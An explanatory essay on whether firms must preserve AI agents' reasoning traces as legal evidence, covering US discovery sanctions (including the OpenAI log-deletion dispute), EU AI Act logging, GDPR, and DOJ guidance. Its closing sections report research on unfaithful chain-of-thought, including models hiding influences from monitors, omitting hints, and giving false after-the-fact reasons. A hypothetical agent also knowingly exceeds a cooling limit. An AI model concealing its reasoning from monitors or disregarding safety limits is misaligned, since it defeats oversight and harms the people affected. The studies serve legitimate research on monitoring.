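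The chip designer Rambus went wrong earlier, while it was planning patent lawsuits against manufacturers. It adopted a retention policy and held "shred days" at which employees destroyed documents. In *Micron v. Rambus* (2011), a federal appeals court agreed that Rambus had destroyed evidence it had a duty to keep, because it could foresee the lawsuits it intended to bring. A retention policy does not excuse deletions made after a company should have expected a lawsuit, even if the company applies the policy to every document alike.

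### OpenAI's deleted conversations

The largest dispute so far over deleting AI records arose in the copyright litigation in which OpenAI later had to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations. The Times sued in December 2023 and wrote to OpenAI the next month asking it to preserve ChatGPT's outputs. OpenAI continued to delete conversations that users had erased or marked as temporary. In January 2025 the news organisations asked the court to order OpenAI to preserve output logs, including those containing their content. OpenAI replied that it had no technology for identifying which conversations contained that content.

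On 13 May 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" all output log data that it would otherwise delete from then on. The order covered conversations that users had asked OpenAI to delete and those that privacy laws might require it to delete. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*, report that Wang thought it too early to weigh proportionality and, a few days later, refused to reconsider the order.

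OpenAI objected that the order made it break its promises to people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the Times's request inappropriate and a bad precedent. Vincent Monaco, an OpenAI engineer, swore in a declaration that a system for searching the logs for particular content would be very costly to build and maintain.

Stein, the district judge, rejected the company's objection on 26 June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he considered it a "permissible inference" that some users delete conversations because they have been infringing copyright. If so, the surviving conversations would understate the infringement. The same worry would apply to traces if a haulier could choose which ones to delete, but less so if every trace were deleted at the same age.

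The parties later agreed to end the order, and Wang approved their agreement on 9 October. OpenAI's duty to save newly deleted data stopped as of 26 September, about four and a half months after it began. The company still had to keep the data it had already saved, except data on requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving conversations from listed accounts.

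European users thus got an exclusion that Americans did not. But the right to erasure in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has an exception for data needed for legal claims.

### The sanctions motion

The news organisations had already asked for sanctions over the logs in January 2026. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs but put off deciding on sanctions, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The news organisations asked for sanctions again on 9 July, after questioning Monaco under oath a second time.

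Their *Memorandum of Law in Support of News Plaintiffs' Motion for Sanctions* (2026) accuses OpenAI of deleting billions of consumer conversations and nearly all the logs from its service for developers, and of continuing to delete data after Wang's order. When OpenAI assembled the 20 million conversations, it had to replace more than a million because it had deleted the originals, and it replaced another 731,402 because of what it called a processing error. The plaintiffs put the replacements at 10% of the sample, but these two figures add up to closer to 9%. According to the plaintiffs, Monaco testified that OpenAI considered how to comply with the order, decided that it would be hard and took no steps. Much of that testimony is blacked out in the public version.

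The motion also describes the search tools that OpenAI allegedly hid. According to the plaintiffs, the company kept recent conversations in searchable tables for 30 days before deleting or compressing them, and by June 2023 it had assembled a collection of 78 million conversations with identifying details removed. If the plaintiffs are right, OpenAI could have saved only the relevant conversations, and its denials helped bring about the sweeping order that it then attacked as an invasion of privacy.

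In the motion, the plaintiffs ask the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations, to treat it as proven that ChatGPT's logs show substantial copying, to inform the jury, and to make OpenAI pay their costs. They invoke Rule 37(e), but for anything deleted after 13 May 2025 their better route may be Rule 37(b), which lets courts punish disobedience of a court order and would not require them to prove that OpenAI intended to deprive them of evidence. They also rely on the court's inherent power to punish misconduct. That seems weaker as a response to the deletions, because the drafters of Rule 37(e) meant it to displace that power for lost electronic data.

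OpenAI filed its answer to the sanctions motion in mid-August. MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026) reports that the company accused the plaintiffs of seeking an "end run around proving their case" and said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars on discovery. According to Mealey's' *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026), OpenAI described the events at issue as routine for a heavily litigated case. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* also accuses the Times of secretly deleting evidence of the newspaper's own use of OpenAI's models, a harsher description of the ChatExplorer loss than Wang's.

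The court appears not to have ruled on the July motion by early December 2026. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) explains that Stein is considering whether to decide the fair use question without a trial, and the motion bears on what evidence OpenAI may use. Until there is a ruling, the case shows that a judge can order a provider to stop deleting, but not what the penalty is for disobeying.

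### Zero data retention

Customers have good reasons to ask a provider not to store their prompts and outputs. A hospital may not want patients' details on another company's servers, and a law firm may want to protect its clients' secrets. Data that nobody stores can't leak in a breach. European law also requires companies to keep no more personal data than they need.

Despite its name, the arrangement allows some data to be kept. Providers make exceptions for legal obligations and misuse, and Anthropic also keeps data from its most capable models for a time. Products that carry information from one request to the next, such as hosted agents, need stored data to work. A customer should check which exceptions apply to the agent it uses.

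Zero data retention also covers only the provider's copy. The haulier can still keep its own log of the tool calls, their results and any summaries, but once the provider has deleted the raw trace, it could be recovered only from the encrypted version.

OpenAI told customers in June 2025 that Wang's order did not affect those with zero data retention, but a court may still be able to reach such an arrangement. Subject to Inquiry, a blog by the law firm McGuireWoods, points out that a customer may have control of its data if it has the right to export it or to have the provider suspend deletion. A haulier that can turn off zero data retention for its own account may therefore have to do so once it expects a lawsuit about something its agent is still doing.

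### Is never storing a trace different from deleting it?

Rule 37(e) applies when electronic information "is lost". A company could argue that it can't lose what it never kept, and that a duty to preserve evidence doesn't require it to create any. TorrentSpy's operators tried a version of this argument in their *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Defendants' Motion for Review*, objecting that the logs would exist only if the court compelled the operators to create them.

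The argument failed because the information already existed in RAM. Rogers (2007) points out in *The Sky Is Not Falling!* that the operators could have recorded it by turning on their server's logging function. A reasoning trace also already exists, because the model has to generate the text to use it. Saving a copy therefore does not require anyone to write a new document.

Before anyone expects litigation, a company may delete a trace or decline to store it without penalty. Afterwards, a judge is likely to look at why the company chose not to store it. A haulier that has used zero data retention since it bought the agent can point to an ordinary reason, but one that adopts it the week after a claim arrives has chosen not to keep possible evidence. In *WeRide v. Kun Huang* (2020), a self-driving car company sued a rival. After the court ordered the rival to preserve evidence, its staff moved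 to a messaging app with disappearing messages. The rival had also left its automatic deletion of emails running. The judge entered judgment against the rival without a trial on the merits.

Using an outside company does not necessarily help either. A month before Chooljian's hearing, TorrentSpy's operators began sending requests through a contractor called Panther, so that the data no longer reached their own servers. She found that they still controlled the data because they could change the routing at any time. The haulier has less control over the raw trace than TorrentSpy's operators had over their data, but it controls whether its own software saves summaries, tool calls and encrypted reasoning.

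### Companies that can expect disputes

If a haulier's agent plans 90,000 deliveries a year and one in 10,000 leads to a legal claim, the haulier will face about nine claims a year. It can expect lawsuits, but it doesn't know which traces they will concern.

Judges have generally required something more specific than that knowledge before finding a duty to preserve. Otherwise, large companies could never delete anything. But the frequency of complaints can affect whether a retention period is reasonable. In *Lewy v. Remington Arms* (1988), a woman injured by a rifle wanted the judge to tell the jury to draw an inference from the manufacturer's disposal of complaints after three years. The appeals court told the trial judge to consider how often similar complaints had arisen, how serious they were and whether the company had adopted the policy in bad faith. It suggested that three years might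 be long enough to keep telephone messages but too short for customer complaints.

*Lewy* predates the current Rule 37(e), so poor judgment in setting a retention period would no longer justify an adverse inference in federal court. The case is still a sensible guide to what a company should keep. After five similar claims about ignored cooling limits, the haulier should expect another, and a judge could reasonably ask why it was still deleting the records of runs in which the agent exceeded a cooling limit.

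At this scale, the volume of text is a poor excuse for not keeping traces. If each run produced 50,000 tokens of reasoning, at roughly four bytes each, a year of traces would take about 18 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card. Cost is a better argument for a provider handling billions of responses, and privacy is a good argument at either scale. But neither is a strong reason against keeping traces only for runs that end in damaged goods, a complaint or a breached limit.

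### A complaint on day 12

Suppose the provider deletes raw traces after 30 days and the clinic's letter demanding $400,000 arrives on day 12.

| Day | Event | The haulier's duty to preserve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent reroutes the lorry | None |
| 1 | The haulier learns that the medicines have spoiled | Arguably begins |
| 12 | The clinic's letter arrives | Has certainly begun |
| 30 | The provider deletes the raw trace | Continues |
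| 45 | The clinic sues | Continues |

The haulier has 18 days to act after the letter. It must stop any automatic deletion in its own systems and keep the agent log, the summary and the encrypted reasoning. A judge might decide that this duty began on day 1, before the letter came, because a $400,000 loss of medicines is the kind of event that leads to claims.

The raw trace is harder, because the haulier probably doesn't control it. In *Silvestri v. General Motors* (2001), a federal appeals court held that a party who can't preserve important evidence because someone else owns it must still warn the opponent that it may disappear. The haulier should therefore ask the provider to keep the trace, and should tell the clinic about the 30-day limit. This takes two emails, and a haulier that sends neither will have trouble showing that it took reasonable steps.

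The provider can refuse, because a company outside a dispute generally has no duty to preserve evidence for it. A subpoena could change that, but the clinic would have to sue before day 30 and persuade a judge to allow the subpoena earlier than usual. It would be quicker for the clinic to write to the provider with a claim against it. If the clinic has grounds to say that the model was defective, the provider should then expect to be sued and must stop the deletion.

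If the provider deletes the trace on day 30 after the haulier has sent both warnings, the clinic has no remedy against the haulier under Rule 37(e). If the haulier's own log is deleted on day 30 because nobody changed a setting, the judge can order measures to cure the prejudice but cannot order an adverse inference. An adverse inference would require worse conduct, such as a manager reading the summary on day 13, seeing the nine hours compared with the six, and telling the engineers to leave the deletion running.

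## What must be recorded for regulators and prosecutors?

The duty to preserve evidence for a lawsuit begins only when a company should expect one. Regulators can require records earlier, and the European Union has passed a law requiring companies to log what some AI systems do from their first day in service. But the law does not mention reasoning traces, and legislators have postponed its logging rules until at least December 2027. American prosecutors have new instructions to ask how well a company can reconstruct what its AI did, but the instructions do not require anyone to keep a trace.

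### Logs under the AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) puts its heaviest duties on systems that it classifies as high-risk. Some are high-risk because people use them in fields listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, education, credit scoring and border control. Others are part of products with their own safety rules, such as medical devices and lifts. Five of the Act's provisions concern records.

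| Article | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| 21(2) | Provider | Give an authority access to those logs on a reasoned request |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| 73 | Provider | Report and investigate serious incidents |

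The European Commission's *Article 12* requires logging that helps people identify risks and substantial changes in the system, monitor it after it goes on sale, and supervise it in use. It sets minimum contents for the logs only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must show the times of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who checked the result.

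In the clinic's case, the model's developer deleted the trace after 30 days, so a six-month retention period would be long enough to save it. But Article 19, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep only the logs "under their control". Under the Act, the provider is whoever puts an AI system on the market or into service under its own name, so a software firm that builds a recruitment agent on Claude is the agent's provider, even though Anthropic develops and runs the model. The firm must keep its own logs, but these do not include the raw trace. Article 25(4) requires the firm and its supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the firm needs to comply. The firm could use that clause to ask for reasoning text, but only if the Act requires the firm to log it.

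An injured person can't use Article 21(2), because it gives access only to public authorities, which must keep what they obtain confidential.

Article 73 covers incidents that lead to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. The provider generally has 15 days to report after learning of the incident, 10 if someone has died, and 2 for the most widespread incidents or disruption of critical infrastructure. Under Article 73(6), it must then investigate, and it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has told the authorities. For an agent, this could rule out rewriting the system prompt, switching to a newer model or wiping the agent's saved state. But Article 73(6) protects the system more clearly than its records. A provider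 could leave the agent unchanged while scheduled deletion erased the reasoning that preceded the incident.

If the haulier operated in the EU, its route-planning agent would probably not be high-risk. Annex III covers safety components in the management of road traffic, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, explains that a system intended only to optimise performance or make a service more efficient has no safety function. If the agent also assigned deliveries to drivers according to their past behaviour, it would fall under the Act's employment category. The haulier would then have to keep logs because of the risk to its drivers, and those logs might incidentally help a clinic whose medicines had spoiled.

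### Does "logs" include reasoning text?

The appliedAI Institute, a German research organisation, points out that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record. Article 12 defines logs as recorded "events". A tool call is plainly an event, but the sentences a model writes before the call are arguably just content. The list of what biometric systems must log at a minimum supports this narrow reading, since it consists of times, inputs and the identities of the people who checked the result.

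The purposes in Article 12 support a broader reading, since it expressly requires the recording of events relevant to identifying risks. Suppose a recruitment agent rejects a candidate after writing in its reasoning that her surname suggests she may need a visa. Its tool calls show only that it opened her application and moved it to another folder. An authority looking for discrimination would learn far more from the reasoning than from the tool calls.

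This text does not seem to require keeping every word of reasoning, but a provider that knows its agent sometimes writes such sentences would find it harder to justify logging none of them. If the provider can read the reasoning, an authority could reasonably expect it to scan for signs of known risks and keep the passages it finds. A firm that receives only summaries could scan those instead, but a summary may omit the sentence about the surname.

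Even with a complete trace, an authority might not be able to tell which step in a run caused the outcome. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) illustrates the problem with an invented chain of four steps. The second step retrieves information, the fourth acts on it, and the first and third do nothing. The fourth step follows the retrieved information 90% of the time, and the second and fourth steps contribute equally to a result between 0 and 1.

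An investigator can measure the effect of a step by making the system repeat it many times and comparing the average result with the original. Suppose the original result was 1 and the system also reruns every later step. Repeating the useless first step then lowers the average to 0.5, and so does repeating the retrieval. The first step looks important only because rerunning the later steps changes the retrieval too.

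The investigator can avoid this error by reusing the original run's random numbers in the later steps. The useless steps then correctly show no effect, and the retrieval still lowers the average to 0.5. But in about one run in ten, the fourth step does the opposite of what the retrieved information suggests. In those runs, the direct and indirect effects of the retrieval cancel out, so the retrieval also scores zero even though it affected the result.

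Mahale concludes that the record must include the random values used in the original run, and knows of no monitoring tool that stores everything the full calculation needs. He used a mathematical model and had no live system to test it on. Still, the example is a useful warning to anyone drafting a logging rule, because a provider could save all of an agent's reasoning and be unable to reconstruct the decision well enough to find its cause.

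### The delay and the missing standard

The Act's main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, signed on 8 July 2026, postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products. The logging duties in Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) now apply from the same dates.

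One reason the legislators gave was that technical standards had arrived late, making compliance more burdensome than expected. A company that follows a European standard listed in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to comply with the part of the Act that the standard covers. Without such a standard, the company has to work out for itself what counts as adequate logging.

ComplexDiscovery's *When the agent becomes a witness* notes that Article 86 of the Act, which entitles people to an explanation of certain decisions made with high-risk systems, has applied since August. Mahale sees a gap, because people can already demand explanations but companies do not yet have to keep the logs that would support them. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because Articles 73 and 86 concern only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk have been postponed. It is therefore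 doubtful whether anyone must yet report an incident under Article 73 or explain a decision under Article 86.

Two logging standards are on the way, the international ISO/IEC 24970 and the European prEN 18229-1. According to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026), the international standard supplies the technical content and the European one connects it to the AI Act's requirements. In October 2025, the European standards bodies promised the Act's standards by the last quarter of 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). Neither logging standard appears to be out. The final ballot on ISO/IEC 24970 opened on 28 August 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery, but ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* still listed it as a final draft in early December. The catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*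 gives a publication date of 30 May 2027, which would leave companies about six months to adapt.

An earlier draft of the international standard, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), defines a log broadly enough to include reasoning. A log covers information about a system's "operation, behaviour, inputs, outputs or context", which can include generated text, decisions and communication between the system and its components. But the opening clauses don't name reasoning text or require anyone to log it. Companies choose which events to record based on the risks. The draft says that logging costs money, can slow a system down and may have to be limited to protect privacy.

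The draft requires a company to explain and justify its criteria for choosing which events to log. If the final version keeps this requirement, a company that leaves out reasoning text may have to explain why in writing before anything goes wrong. A company that wrote in 2027 that it discards reasoning to protect users' privacy would be more believable in court than one that first offered this explanation after an accident.

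### When data protection limits storage

Data protection law overrides both six-month rules where they conflict with it. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), companies may keep personal data in identifiable form only as long as a stated purpose requires, and they need a legal basis for every use of the data.

The meaning of "logs" also matters under the GDPR. If the AI Act requires a company to keep reasoning text, the company can rely on that legal obligation as its GDPR basis for keeping it. Otherwise it needs another basis, usually a legitimate interest that outweighs the interests of the people the text describes. A company that misjudges what it must keep risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover under the AI Act if it keeps too little, and up to €20 million or 4% under the GDPR if it keeps too much.

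Storing reasoning text is also harder to justify than storing a list of tool calls, because the text may include speculation about people. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that data from which a sensitive fact can be inferred, such as a person's sexual orientation, gets the same extra protection as data that states the fact. A recruitment agent's remark that a gap in a candidate's career "may reflect illness" would probably get this protection, whether or not the candidate had been ill. The GDPR allows companies to process such data when they need it for legal claims, but that exception fits the trace of a disputed decision much better than the traces of 90,000 uneventful ones.

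People can also ask for stored data about themselves without suing anyone. In *YS* (2014), the Court of Justice held that an official's legal analysis of an immigration application was not the applicant's personal data, but that the facts about the applicant in it were. In *Nowak* (2017), it held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's exam script were the candidate's personal data. An AI recruitment agent's assessment of a job applicant looks more like the examiner's comments, so the applicant could probably ask for that part of the trace if the company had not already deleted it. The company could object that disclosure would reveal trade secrets or harm other people, but it would have to weigh those interests against the applicant's and could not refuse everything.

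Extending retention only after a complaint or a breached limit would reduce the amount of personal data stored, but it works only if someone notices the problem before the trace is deleted. A rejected job applicant may not suspect discrimination until long after that, so six months is a better minimum than 30 days for decisions of that kind.

### Presuming a defect when the evidence is withheld

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products without proof of negligence. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after that date.

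The directive would not help the clinic, because only natural persons can claim and it excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes. A patient who fell ill after taking the spoiled medicine could claim against the company that made the agent, and possibly against the model's developer as the maker of a defective component. The haulier only used the agent, so she would need another legal ground to sue the haulier.

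Many European countries have nothing like American discovery, so Article 9 of the directive is a significant change. Once the patient has presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must be able to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence "at its disposal". The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can take steps to protect trade secrets. It can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an accessible and understandable form, which would matter a good deal to someone faced with 50,000 tokens of raw reasoning.

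Article 9 applies only to the parties to the case. If the patient sued the agent's maker but not the model's developer, the maker could truthfully say it never had the raw trace. The patient, like the clinic, would do better to sue both.

Under Article 10(2)(a), the court must presume that the product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as Article 9 requires. The patient doesn't have to prove that the defendant meant to deprive her of the evidence, as she would to obtain an adverse inference in an American federal court. If the model's developer handed over only a summary after the court ordered it to produce the raw trace, it would have to prove that the model was not defective, which would probably be worse for it than disclosing the trace. The presumption covers only the defect, so the patient would still have to show that the defect caused her illness, unless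 another presumption in Article 10 applied.

A company that deleted its traces on an ordinary schedule, however, no longer has them "at its disposal", so it has probably not failed to disclose anything. On this reading, the directive gives companies a reason to hand over the traces they have, and perhaps also to have fewer of them.

Two other parts of Article 10 reduce that temptation. Under the first, the court must presume a defect if the product breached mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. The directive's recitals give the example of a product without the legally required means to log its operation. Claimants can therefore use a breach of the AI Act's logging rules to trigger the presumption, but only for high-risk systems and only once those rules apply.

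The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the patient shows that they are likely. She could argue that this rule applies when nobody kept an AI agent's reasoning. The manufacturer could answer that the difficulty comes from missing evidence rather than technical complexity. No court has decided the point, and the manufacturer may rebut any of these presumptions.

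### The Justice Department's new questions

On 3 December 2026, Attorney General Todd Blanche sent federal prosecutors a memorandum on how to assess the compliance programmes of companies that use AI, which the Trump administration calls "Super Intelligence". The US Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Super Intelligence Task Force Issues Guidance for Corporate Compliance* (2026) says the memorandum concerns companies that develop, deploy or use AI, so it covers hauliers as well as model developers. Prosecutors consider a company's compliance programme when deciding whether to charge it and on what terms to settle.

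The Department of Justice now tells prosecutors to ask whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what its AI system did and of the human instructions, decisions, warnings and actions around the company's use of AI, according to *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026). They are also to ask whether independent staff could rebuild an agent's actions across several systems and outside companies, and whether the company could preserve evidence once an investigation began.

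Blanche's memo also singles out zero data retention. Prosecutors should ask whether choosing it was reasonable given the risks, and whether the company kept other evidence. A hospital that stops its AI supplier from storing patients' details but keeps a full agent log itself should be able to answer both questions well. That will be harder for a trading firm that lets an agent move client money, keeps no records and can't explain an unlawful trade.

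The memo states that it "creates no new legal obligations" and requires no particular recordkeeping procedure (quoted in Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*). A company can't commit an offence merely by having logs that fall short of what the memo describes. But if its agent does something unlawful, the company may lose leniency because of poor records.

A good agent log would probably be enough to answer most of these questions without any reasoning text, since it shows what the agent did and which people approved it. The reference to warnings is less clear, but it seems to mean warnings that people gave or received, and perhaps nobody read the passage in which the haulier's agent compared nine hours with six. A prosecutor might still ask why the haulier had no way of noticing such passages.

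Reasoning text may matter more when a prosecutor must prove someone's state of mind. Robinson reports that unexpected behaviour by an AI system does not by itself make a company criminally liable, and that the usual requirements of knowledge or intent still apply. For some offences, it is enough that a person took deliberate steps to avoid confirming what they strongly suspected, which is called wilful blindness. A manager who read several traces describing fraud and then switched off reasoning summaries to avoid seeing more would risk being found wilfully blind, but one who had never switched them on would not, unless other evidence showed that they suspected fraud.

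The government has set a relaxed standard for its own records. The National Archives told federal agencies in August that using an AI platform does not in itself create a federal record. When a record does arise, it may be "transitory" or "intermediary", and staff can destroy it once they no longer need it or have created the next record. A draft that an agent writes while preparing a final report could easily qualify. The guidance does not govern discovery, but a company under investigation may point out that the government lets its own staff discard much of what prosecutors want companies to be able to reconstruct.

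### Incident reports in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. The report must contain the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short, plain-language description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report.

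The clinic's loss would not qualify. SB 53 mainly covers catastrophic harm, which it defines as death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage, and cases where a loss of control over a model causes injury or death. Neither state requires developers to attach reasoning traces to a report or keep them for a set period. California also exempts the reports from its public records law, so an injured person could not obtain one through a records request.

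SB 53 requires developers to report a model that deceives them to evade their controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Such deception would be hard to recognise without traces, because the model's actions may look like an ordinary mistake and the clearest sign of it may be a sentence in the model's reasoning. A developer that deletes its traces quickly may therefore never learn that it had an incident to report.

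## How well does a trace show why the agent acted?

Suppose the clinic obtains the raw trace and reads that the route takes nine hours but the cooling is rated for six. It concludes that the agent knowingly risked spoiling the medicines. That conclusion assumes the trace is faithful, meaning it is a record of the factors that actually produced the model's output. A trace can be unfaithful even if every sentence in it is true. The agent might have picked the route because it came first in a list, and then written only about cost and cooling.

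Experiments since 2025 show that traces often leave out factors that changed a model's answer, especially small details that nobody drew attention to. Traces are more informative when a task is too hard for the model to do without writing out the steps.

### How researchers test faithfulness

Researchers usually can't determine why a model made a choice by examining its internals, so they introduce a cause themselves. They record the model's answer to a question, then ask it again with one addition, usually a hint toward a different answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the trace mentions the hint.

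Suppose engineers take 200 orders that the haulier's agent sent by an inland road. They run each order again after adding a note to the customer's file that the depot manager likes the coastal road. The agent keeps to the inland road in 150 cases, which can't be used to measure faithfulness because the note didn't change the route. It switches in the other 50, and the note appears in the trace in 20 of them. The faithfulness rate is 20 ÷ 50, or 40%.

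Some of the 50 switches may have happened by chance. If the agent also switches in 5 of the 200 orders when the engineers rerun them without the note, only about 45 switches are due to the note, and the rate is nearer 44%. *CRoS* (2026), which proposes a way to train models to write more faithful traces, reduces this problem by using open-ended questions that the model first answered correctly. On such questions, a model is unlikely to give the hint's wrong answer by chance.

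*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that a trace can fail to mention a hint without being unfaithful. The test counts any omission against the trace because it assumes that a model's internal computation could be written out as a neat series of steps. This is a good reason not to call an incomplete trace a lie, since a human dispatcher who explains her choice of road leaves things out too. But the clinic may still need to know about the factor that the trace omits.

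### Have traces become more faithful since 2025?

The usual benchmark is Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), which put six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that, in that study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The unfaithful traces tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so a long trace does not necessarily disclose what influenced the answer. When training led models to exploit hints for reward, they acknowledged doing so in their traces less than 2% of the time.

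Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. He used another model to classify the traces from those cases, and it labeled 7,161 of them, or 69.7%, as acknowledging the hint. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%.

The rise from 25% to 70% doesn't show that models improved, because DeepSeek-R1 was in both studies and its score almost doubled, to 74.8% in Young's. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judge was more lenient, and that the company hosting the model may have updated it. A second scoring method, applied to the same 10,276 cases, gave 82.6% instead of 69.7%. Comparisons within Young's test are more reliable, and in those the newer models did better than their predecessors. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale scored 89.9% against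 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen3.5-27B scored 68.3% against 56.3% for QwQ-32B.

How often traces acknowledged a hint also depended on the type of hint. The rate was 79.4% for hints that came from unauthorised access to an answer key, 53.9% for those that cited a Stanford professor, and 35.5% for those that cited the model's own supposed earlier answer. If agents behave similarly, a trace is more likely to show that an agent used a leaked password than that it deferred to a manager's known preference.

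Using a cruder keyword search, Young found that about 87.5% of the traces referred to the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's open-weight model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. A claimant who receives only the agent's final message may therefore miss most of what the trace would reveal, even though the trace is incomplete.

### Details that nobody flagged

A planted hint is often conspicuous, whereas the detail that sways a real agent may be a passing remark. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan and Cooper Stickland, 2026) tested seven models, including three from the Claude 4.5 family, with details that should not have mattered, such as a patient mentioning that Mercury was in retrograde or a user remarking that people had criticised an airline's labour practices. When the detail changed a model's output,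 a second model checked the reasoning for signs of its influence. This monitor had an easier job than a lawyer would, because the researchers told it exactly which detail to look for.

The table shows how often the monitor found the influence. In the second column, the instructions explicitly told the model to act on the detail and hide that it had done so. In the last two columns, the detail was incidental, and in the final one the developer had also told the model to focus on relevant factors.

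| Task | Told to use the detail and hide it | Incidental detail | Incidental detail, told to focus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday choice between two options | 62% | 16% | 5% |
| Rating essays, job candidates, patients or poems | 68% | 57% | 25% |
| Hard questions, with a pattern in earlier answers | 60% | 5% for six models, 75% for the seventh | Not tested |
| Choosing a software library | 94% | 93% | 57% |

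Models were bad at hiding an influence when told to, because the instruction tended to appear in their reasoning. In two of the four tasks, the incidental details were much harder to find.

The last column should worry anyone who relies on traces. A haulier might sensibly instruct its agent to consider only price, timing and road conditions. In the test with everyday choices, a similar instruction removed most signs of the irrelevant detail's influence from the trace but barely reduced the influence itself. Anyone who reads a trace therefore also needs the system prompt, because an innocent instruction can change what the trace contains.

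Traces can also omit important parts of a model's decision when no details have been planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found such omissions when it checked explanations of ordinary behaviour by changing parts of the prompt.

The problem persists in the newest models. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, which reports a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use its reasoning. OpenAI now stresses the need for auditing techniques that go beyond reading the model's reasoning. The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so it is a weaker guide to ordinary work such as planning deliveries.

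### Does the written reasoning affect the answer?

Researchers can also alter the trace itself and see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the text may be decoration.

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three open-weight models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Einstein appeared in over 99% of the answers. The researchers then inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning giving a reason to leave Einstein out. Across 50 such requests, the item targeted for omission appeared in only 7% to 44% of answers, depending on the model and the reason, so the inserted text clearly affected the output.

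They then asked the models why the item was missing. The experiment covered 75,000 responses, including 30,000 to these follow-up questions. When the inserted reason was outlandish (hatred of humans, for example), the models acknowledged it in 1% to 18% of cases. When it was plausible, they did so in 14% to 71%. Otherwise they usually gave an unrelated reason, such as wanting a variety of scientific fields. The inserted sentences were artificial, but the result suggests that if an operations manager asks the haulier's agent the next morning why it chose the route, the reply may have little to do with the choice. The original trace is better evidence because the reply is new text, written after the choice was made.

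Other experiments found that altering the reasoning often did not change the answer. In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) reversed the first step in the reasoning of an agent built on GPT-4o, an older model. The final answer stayed much the same on 92% of general knowledge questions and 96% of science questions, but on only 20% of mathematics questions. These percentages deserve little weight because the paper describes both a set of 500 questions and an audit of 30 traces, and the three percentages can't all come from 30 traces. Khanzadeh also notes that the agent often spotted the false step and corrected it, in which case the unchanged answer suggests that the agent was using its written reasoning. In *Decorative Chain-of-Thought*, Saffarini tested eleven frontier models and found that the written reasoning did not drive the answer in roughly a fifth of trials.

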